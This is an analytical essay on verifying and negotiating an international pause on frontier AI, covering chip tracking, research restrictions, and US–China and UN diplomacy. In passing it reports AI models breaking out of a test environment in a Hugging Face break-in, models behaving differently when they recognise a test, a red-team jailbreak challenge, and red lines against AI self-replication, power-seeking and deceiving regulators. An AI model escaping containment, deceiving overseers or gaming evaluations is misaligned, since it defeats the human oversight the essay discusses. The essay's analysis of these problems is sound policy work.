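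Inspectors would start by recording each new chip at the factory and following it through testing, packaging and delivery to a declared facility. Older chips are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are located. Epoch AI's survey, which looked only for large data centres, covered 15% of the chips.

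Satellites can help find data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. In the one open study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an automated classifier recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts (enough for about 10,000 H100s) but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller data centres look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and their electricity use is less distinctive. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do much better.

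This leaves a large gap between what satellites can find and what MIRI wants to prohibit. If 16 H100s take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, 10,000 of them take about 28 hours. A facility near the limit of satellite detection could therefore break the agreement in little more than a day, so the draft depends on chip records and domestic searches to find much smaller sites. A cap of 10²⁷ operations, which Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to *Keep the Future Human*, would be easier to check by satellite because the same facility would need more than three years to reach it. But that cap would allow models trained with a thousand times as much computing, so negotiators need to consider verification when they choose the cap.

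Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what the chips are being used for. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does. Inspectors could require slower connections, which would make training impractical but still allow finished models to run. Other tools would monitor chips from the outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that records data entering and leaving a cluster, so that both sides can later compare the record with what the owner declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the current a chip draws matches its declared task. Its measurements cover only one model of Nvidia chip, on a test bench rather than in a working data centre.

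Inspectors could also repeat parts of a training run. A developer would periodically save copies of the model during training, along with a record of the data used, and an inspector would rerun short segments to see whether they gave the reported result. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version for companies that pay others to train models. It first checks that nobody has altered the stored records, then repeats selected steps in a protected part of a processor. It needs relatively little computation because it checks only small samples. A treaty would need a version that rival governments trusted.

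Mechanisms built into AI chips could eventually replace many human inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed security processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, that would count operations and could destroy its own secret keys if anyone broke in. No prototype exists for a related idea, in which several countries would have to approve a training run before the chips could start it. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five more years to develop chips that are secure enough for rival states. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that even then, older chips would stay in use for years with few or no security guarantees of this kind.

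States would not have to wait for these tools. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often take their place. An inspector who cannot tell what a machine is computing can still insist that the owner switch it off. Whether verification is possible today therefore depends less on engineering than on whether governments and companies would let foreign inspectors into their most valuable buildings.

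Whistleblowers may reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. A large secret project needs many engineers, and one of them could report it. MIRI's draft would cancel any contract that forbids such reports and have member states offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Some governments would see this as encouraging their citizens to betray their country, though they might tolerate it if it also gave them informants abroad.

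These methods are more useful together because they fail for different reasons. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87.5%. That is far above the one-third chance at which cheating stopped being worthwhile in the earlier two-developer example. In practice, the methods would not be fully independent, since a state able to deceive one might deceive another.

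### After a breach

Under MIRI's draft, a state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation didn't satisfy the accuser, the executive council could order an inspection, and the accused state would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The council could then demand closer monitoring, make the state give up its chips, or call for sanctions.

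The council consists at first of the United States and China, and it can order an inspection only if both agree. This is a serious flaw in the draft, because either country could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models its procedure, an inspection that one state requests goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

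As a last resort, the draft would allow members to sabotage AI projects or attack data centres, and would forbid others to retaliate. That threat might deter a small country, but it is hardly usable between nuclear powers, because an attack could start a much worse war than the one the agreement is meant to prevent. If the United States or China broke the agreement, the real penalty would be that the other resumed development. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger alternative, in which each country could permanently shut down the other's registered chips. Both would have to accept that a rival could cripple much of their economy, perhaps by mistake.

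States can also leave openly. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Finke suggests only four months, so that members could respond in time if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build. The shorter period makes the agreement easier to accept but gives the remaining members much less warning of a race.

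### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) oversees more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with visiting inspectors, over 1,400 cameras and some 23,000 seals. Its work shows that states will admit foreign inspectors to sensitive sites when they fear the alternative enough. An AGI pause would involve a similar bargain, in which countries may use AI for peaceful purposes if they let others check. Like nuclear inspection, it would depend on scarce physical inputs that few suppliers can make, and on intelligence from member states, which helped the IAEA discover undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea.

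The nuclear comparison is weaker when it comes to what inspectors measure. They can weigh uranium and test how enriched it is, but a chip looks the same whether it is running a model for customers or training a prohibited one. Unlike plutonium, a finished model can be copied in minutes. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability also falls by two-thirds every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not.

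A nuclear treaty can survive some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and built weapons, but the treaty still helped keep the number of nuclear states low. Scher and colleagues want an AI agreement that nobody defeats even once, because they believe a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency has not met that standard. People who expect more limited harm, or who mainly want time to prepare, could accept a system that only makes violations slow, expensive and rare.

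### Could states restrict research?

Computing caps become less effective as researchers find better methods, so MIRI's draft also restricts that research. The restrictions would cover improvements in training general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered facilities, and better AI chips. Officials would classify such work as either controlled, meaning allowed under supervision, or prohibited. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

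Governments could enforce a ban fairly well against organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Most researchers want to obey the law, publish and earn a living, and a ban would make all three difficult for anyone who continued. After the Cold War, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, and governments could make similar offers to AI researchers.

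Enforcement would be much less reliable against small groups. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a new idea with ordinary computers would be hard to find. Even an imperfect ban could be worth having, though. If it slowed efficiency gains from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the cap would have to fall by a factor of only 2.25, rather than nine, over two years. But as AI systems do more of the research, tracking human experts will reveal less, and officials will have to monitor the computers too.

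Scientists would lose much of their freedom to do research. Ilse, the hypothetical researcher who improves training methods, could no longer do her job at any company or university, or teach others how to do it. A method that lets a hospital train a diagnostic system cheaply might also let someone train a general model cheaply, so officials would have to judge individual papers. Safety researchers would face the same problem, because their experiments often show how to make models work better.

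Such secrecy has a precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated free speech. AI research is a much larger field, and most of it has always been public. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary. If the danger is as great as they believe, their argument is strong, because without such limits the cap would soon be impossible to enforce. Someone who thinks the risk is modest could reasonably prefer a shorter pause that did not restrict research.

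### Who decides that a pause may end?

The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence made "broad scientific consensus" on safety one of its conditions for lifting the ban. Existing treaties offer little guidance on how to decide when such a condition has been met. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mainly set out how an individual state may leave.

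Member states could appoint a council of experts to judge whether development could resume. The council would need to be asked a precise question, because experts' answers depend heavily on wording, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers showed. The parties would also have to decide who counted as an expert and how many had to agree. Requiring agreement from two-thirds of machine learning researchers is a very different standard from requiring it from nine-tenths of those who study AI safety. Companies that wanted to resume would have reason to influence either group.

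Finke doubts that governments would let such a council make the final decision. They might weigh unemployment against extinction differently than the scientists would, or accept more risk. One option is for scientists to judge whether particular safety methods have passed agreed tests, and for governments to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The council could not then claim that development was safe in every sense, but it would be answering questions its members were qualified to answer.

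Even a specific test can give false reassurance. Finke describes a team that paid people to try to make its AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. After about 3,000 hours, nobody had succeeded in all ten. When the team opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A council should therefore not accept a test that only a developer's chosen testers have tried to defeat. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a record of solving alignment problems over several years and expert agreement that the methods work.

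The outcome if the parties cannot agree may matter more than the standard itself. MIRI's draft has no end date, and both the United States and China must approve any relaxation, so either government could keep the limits in place. Finke proposes a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for resuming. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end. A government that wanted to resume could therefore refuse every proposal and wait for the pause to end. MIRI's default is safer for anyone who thinks superintelligence could be fatal, but many governments would hesitate to sign an agreement that a rival could prolong indefinitely.

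*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI without waiting for scientific certainty. If courts accepted this, a lack of consensus would be a reason to continue a pause, and those who wanted to end it would have to make the case for safety.

The scientists would also need evidence, which a pause could make harder to get. Under MIRI's draft they could study existing frontier models but not train stronger ones, so they would have to predict whether their methods would work on systems not yet built. MAGIC would allow experiments on stronger systems, but its staff would then provide most of the evidence about the safety of their own project. A council would need outside members with full access to the results and no stake in whether the work continued.

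## Why do scientists and governments in different countries disagree, and what brings them together?

A pause without China would gain only a few months, and American officials usually assume that China would never join one. But Chinese officials and scientists have varied views. Several have rejected calls to slow down, while others have warned, sometimes in Communist Party publications, that AI could escape human control.

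### China's answer to the September call

In his September essay on pacing AI, Amodei also asked the US government to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment. He called for a crackdown on smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. He thought these measures could greatly widen the American lead within three to five years, according to *China Answers the AI "Slowdown" Argument by Advocating Multilateralism* (2026), a Chinese-language report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. He also wanted the two countries to discuss safety.

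China's foreign ministry replied on 14 September through its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, who said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Guo objects to spreading "threat narratives", which could cover both warnings about AI and claims that Chinese AI is a threat. He did not say that AI was safe. The next day the ministry added that a few countries or companies could not find a workable solution alone.

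The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI" in a remark carried by the state-run Global Times (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan points out that the ministry was treating an executive's personal post as White House policy. President Trump had opposed the proposal that weekend, saying the United States had to outrun China.

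In interviews with the Global Times, Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold China back, and Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Most of the experts in these reports study telecoms, trade or policy, so the reports provide little evidence of what Chinese AI scientists think.

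Their main objection is still a good one. Amodei argues that a larger lead would let American companies slow down without being overtaken. That makes sense for an American, but China would have to accept a permanent disadvantage so that American companies could be cautious. Ma's prediction has held up less well. The speed limit in Amodei's proposed law would apply to American companies, and Anthropic has since postponed training its next models. Altman said in November that OpenAI had also slowed its internal work, "at a real competitive cost".

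### Warnings in official Chinese publications

Chinese officials do not all rank AI's dangers the same way. In an essay published on 13 September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, put threats to social stability from deepfakes and influence operations first, and cyberthreats second. He did not mention human extinction, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Chen runs an agency that deals with spies and subversion, so his list may reflect his job as much as a national view.

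After the break-in at Hugging Face, the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, published Zhong Yan's *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026). Zhong wrote that people increasingly see loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction, and cited both Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% risk and LeCun's scepticism. He called for faster governance and firmly rejected refusing to develop AI. He criticised American policy for paying too little attention to safety and European policy for discouraging innovation.

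Qing Yuan (2026) gave a starker warning in the journal's November issue, writing in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. The article also warned that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people intended, and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage on 27 November.

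An article in *Qiushi* does not set policy, but the journal's editors are unlikely to print one that contradicts the leadership. The warning is therefore good evidence that Chinese officials can discuss extinction openly and that at least some take it seriously, though it gives no reason to think they want to slow down. Qing calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross and for human control of AI, but also wants room to experiment and condemns unilateral export controls.

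Qing also recommends that countries build trust by starting with subjects that are not politically sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the association AI Safety Connect, would start with the dangers of AI. In *If AI Has a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?* (2026), an interview with the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, he says China and the United States should first agree on limits concerning loss of control and malicious use, beginning with ways to detect and respond to incidents. Qing's approach is easier to follow, but trust between the two governments would have to grow quickly to keep up with AI development.

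### What Chinese scientists say

On 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong, senior Chinese researchers responded to the latest essays by Amodei and Altman. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," he said, and no restrictions should hinder it "simply because of one concern or another" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

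*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Gao would make an exception and restrict systems able to go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Many supporters of a slowdown fear these same systems. But Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If Xue is right, regulators applying Gao's exception would also have to examine, and sometimes delay, models that turn out to be harmless.

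Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI. He offered civil aviation as a model because it combines strict safety rules with innovation, and he wanted companies to be required to report incidents. Aviation is a demanding model, since a manufacturer has to convince regulators that a new airliner is safe before it may carry passengers, and no AI developer could yet give comparable assurance about superintelligence.

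Other Chinese scientists have supported restraint more directly. Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, signed both the pause letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement that May. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, also signed the extinction statement, and in October 2025 he and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Zeng has continued to express his views publicly. *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, published an exchange with him in January 2026, *Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence*. In July he told a forum in Beijing that AI had always carried a risk of human extinction, according to the Chinese news site Guancha.

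Yao and Gao, both distinguished computer scientists, disagree about superintelligence much as Hinton and LeCun do. Chinese and American scientists are therefore not two opposing camps, though they work under different conditions.

### Who can speak freely

In China, it is often hard to separate scientists from officials. Gao runs a state-backed laboratory and advises the government. His remark resembles Deng Xiaoping's slogan that development is the "hard truth", which most Chinese listeners would recognise. He may completely believe what he said, but someone in his position could not easily say the opposite at a public forum. Zeng's career shows that a scientist in China can warn about extinction, but organising colleagues to demand that the government change course would be much riskier.

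The views of employees at Chinese AI companies are the hardest to learn. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public. One of his senior researchers, Chen Deli, said at a conference in November 2025 that AI might take over most human work within 10 to 20 years, and that technology companies should help to protect society. No statement like *Pacing the Frontier* has come from Chinese companies. Their employees may disagree with it, or they may see no safe way to sign one. Nobody has surveyed them properly, so their silence is weak evidence of what they think.

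In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in pledging to define what level of risk is intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. The pledge is voluntary, and each company sets its own limits. But a Chinese developer has already accepted, at least on paper, that it might have to stop developing a model.

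Americans face limits too, though milder ones. Employees sign confidentiality agreements, and many of those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names. Company heads have to consider investors and customers, and administration officials have to consider the president. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Trump called the idea that AI threatens humanity a hoax, so an official who privately disagreed would probably not tell a reporter.

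### The American fear of losing

American officials reject a moratorium mainly because of China. In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent said AI laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. Qi quotes both men, citing Reuters.

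How much the United States would lose depends partly on how far ahead it is, and the estimates seem to conflict. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which Qi cites, puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

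These figures measure different things. If the best score on a test were rising by 3.6% a year, a gap of 2.7% would equal nine months of progress. Scores also rise slowly once models have solved most of a test, so a small gap in scores can hide a large gap in ability. The Chinese newspaper had a reason to emphasise the smaller-sounding figure, and American companies that want export controls have a reason to stress how quickly China is catching up.

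The kind of slowdown matters even more than the size of the lead. Suppose that China is eight months behind and that both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed:

| Kind of slowdown | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|
| Only American developers halve their speed | China draws level after 16 months |
| Both countries halve their speed | China never draws level, and takes 16 months to reach today's American level |
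| Neither country may exceed today's American level | China draws level after eight months |

An American official who hears "slowdown" may picture the first row, while a Chinese official may picture the second, and each would see a loss. The third row should appeal most to China and least to Americans who consider their country's lead essential. An agreement would therefore have to settle both how dangerous AI is and what happens to that lead, and scientists have no special authority on the second question.

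### How each side's suspicion feeds the race

Each government uses the other's statements as a reason not to slow down. American officials say China will not stop, so they oppose a moratorium. Chinese commentators cite this opposition as proof that American talk of slowing down is not serious. When Chinese newspapers denounce the proposed moratorium as a trick, Americans have new evidence that China will not stop.

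Gao's speech supports the American belief, and Amodei's request for export controls supports the Chinese one. But most of the evidence on both sides is public statements, which politicians and state newspapers address partly to their own citizens. Neither government has publicly offered the other a slowdown on stated terms, so nobody knows how either would respond. American officials have done little to test the prediction that the Chinese won't pause.

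Ilse, the hypothetical researcher, has a counterpart named Wei, who works at a Chinese company and shares her fears. He has read Qing's warning and agrees with Zeng. But he cannot safely sign an open letter, and Ilse mostly sees headlines such as "Development is paramount". She puts the chance that Wei's company would hold back at 30%. Wei has read that Amodei wants to widen the American lead, and he makes a similar guess about Ilse's company. Both guesses are far below the two-thirds required in the assurance game, so Ilse and Wei keep working.

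Export controls make this harder to fix because they make Chinese leaders less likely to believe that a proposal to slow down is sincere. Zhu Feida, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, told Lianhe Zaobao that China takes the safety of models seriously but objects to outsiders treating its AI development as a threat. The controls may still slow Chinese developers, and a longer lead gives American companies more room for caution. A negotiator could try to separate export controls from safety, for example by leaving existing controls in place but not making new ones part of a safety plan.

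### Two summits and little in writing

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After their September summit in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. That is more than the two countries had before, and both arrangements are suited to rivals. In 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little, they agreed to notify each other immediately of nuclear accidents that might start a war.

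By early December the status of both arrangements was unclear. Kanchwala reports that Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, apparently held no follow-up meeting on AI at the November summit in Shenzhen.

Gong said in Hong Kong that the countries should make the mechanism work by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. The break-in at Hugging Face shows why these definitions matter. If the two governments had agreed to report any escape from a test environment, the United States would have had to inform China. It would not have had to if they had agreed to report only incidents that damaged the other country. The narrower rule is easier to accept, but it would give no early warning.

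The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. The Chinese account said the countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Xi had used almost the same words at a conference in July, so this was not a new concession.

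Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. It would have gone well beyond what Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024, that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Without a text, each government can later deny what it promised or sincerely remember it differently.

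None of these arrangements limits how fast either country develops AI. They could still make a limit easier to negotiate, because officials who have handled a few incidents together would know whom to call and how much to trust them.

### Europe's reliance on its own law

The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had some grounds for saying that its AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, including loss of control, and to report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. American and Chinese companies must also comply to sell their models in the EU.

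But the Act's duties apply only once a model reaches the European market. One of the two OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased. A company could use a model for years to build better ones without offering it to any European customer. European regulators could ask about this when a related product goes on sale, but by then the risky part might be over. Virkkunen's confidence is therefore more reasonable for products than for automated AI research inside foreign companies.

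The EU still matters to a wider agreement because its law requires frontier AI companies to disclose information and because ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is based there. EU officials may have another reason to prefer the present arrangement, since a deal negotiated between the US and China would require them to apply rules they hadn't written.

### Countries that fear being shut out

For most countries the immediate problem is having too little AI. Citing the World Bank, Qing writes that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the venture capital. Many developing countries lack the computing power and the data in their own languages to build models. Countries that don't build AI also tend to have little say in the rules for it.

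Miailhe says delegates from developing countries were very anxious at a meeting he attended. Some African governments are still trying to supply electricity and internet connections, yet feel they have to join an AI race without the money or preparation for it. They fear a new form of technological dependence.

A worldwide limit on AI could confirm that fear. If chipmakers sold only to members of an agreement, a poor country would have to accept rules it had little say in or go without chips. Even an equal cap on everyone would leave today's leaders with the best models and the most chips. Many governments have seen a similar bargain over nuclear weapons, in which five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs and the others promised never to acquire any.

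Miailhe concludes the opposite, that the race should slow down so that countries have time to share the benefits. Developing countries could gain from this, because a pause in developing frontier models would not stop a hospital in Kenya from adopting models that already exist. Their governments would have a much better reason to support restraint if the leading countries promised access to those models and help with computing power. Without those promises, they could reasonably see a slowdown as something rich countries arranged for themselves.

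China has built its AI diplomacy around this complaint. In the *People's Daily* article *Three Paths for China to Lead Global AI Governance*, Chen Zhimin (2026) presents a right to develop and benefit from AI as part of global governance. He describes the new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, as the first intergovernmental body for AI and says it is open to all countries. China has also set up AI centres with the BRICS countries, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and South-East Asia. This wins China supporters and customers, though that makes the offer no less useful to those who accept it. But an organisation set up to spread AI may be a poor place to negotiate limits on it.

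### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Governments that distrust each other may still trust some of the same scientists. Since October 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western researchers, including Yao, Zhang, Bengio, Hinton and Russell. Their statement from Beijing in March 2024 proposed five red lines:

- **Self-replication or self-improvement.** AI systems should be unable to make copies or better versions of themselves unless people expressly agree to it and assist.
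- **Seeking power.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its developers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines.

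In Venice in September 2024, participants asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them, and asked governments to set red lines that others could verify.

It is already unclear whether two of the red lines have been crossed. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to have crossed the line on cyberattacks or come very close, depending on what counts as serious harm. AI now does much of the work of improving AI, but people still approve and assist, so developers can say they have respected the first line. Nobody had the power to decide whether either line had been crossed, or to act if it had.

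People who disagree with the dialogues' statements need not sign them. This keeps the statements clear but makes them weak evidence of what most scientists think, since organisers mainly invite people who already take catastrophic risks seriously. The statements do show that scientists from different countries can agree on specific limits. They also overlap somewhat with the views of opponents of a slowdown, since Gao's exception for systems that rewrite their own goals is close to the first red line.

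### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* aims to describe the evidence and leaves policy to governments. It came out of the 2023 summit in Britain, and Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of an advisory panel, as did the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, but the writers, not the governments, decided the report's contents.

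This report records disagreement among experts. On loss of control, the first edition said that some consider it implausible, some think it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. This is less useful to campaigners than a joint warning, but it lets readers see where the dispute lies. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may impose useless measures, while those that wait for proof may act too late.

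The second edition, published in February 2026, found that models had improved considerably in mathematics, programming and working independently. It also found that they had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes safety tests less reliable. In 2025 several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help a novice make biological weapons.

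The United States backed the first edition but declined to endorse the second after its administration changed, although the science had not become weaker. A government can therefore ignore a shared assessment with few consequences. It can't as easily deny that the assessment exists, and officials in other countries can still use it.

### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations has a more representative body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality. The Chinese members are Wang Jian, a specialist in cloud computing, and Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The Americans are Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, both computer scientists. Maria Ressa, a Filipino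 journalist and Nobel laureate, is also a member.

The panel must write a yearly summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects for a new UN dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, and excluded military uses. The members can therefore conclude that a danger is serious, but recommending a pause would exceed their mandate. Because they do not represent their governments, a minister cannot simply order one of them to change a finding. On the UN's climate panel, however, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This weakens some sentences but makes it harder for those governments to reject the result.

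Chen notes that China supported the panel. The United States called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and voted against appointing its members. Only Paraguay also voted no, while 117 countries voted in favour.

The American objection is mainly about who should govern AI, and it would remain even if every finding were correct. Xue Lan (2026), in *Global AI Governance: Present State and Opportunities*, says that governance moved during 2026 from forming a consensus to building institutions. That is true of the UN panel and the organisation in Shanghai. But the United States, which has the most capable models, has voted against one of these institutions, and the UN panel's members have no right to inspect those models.
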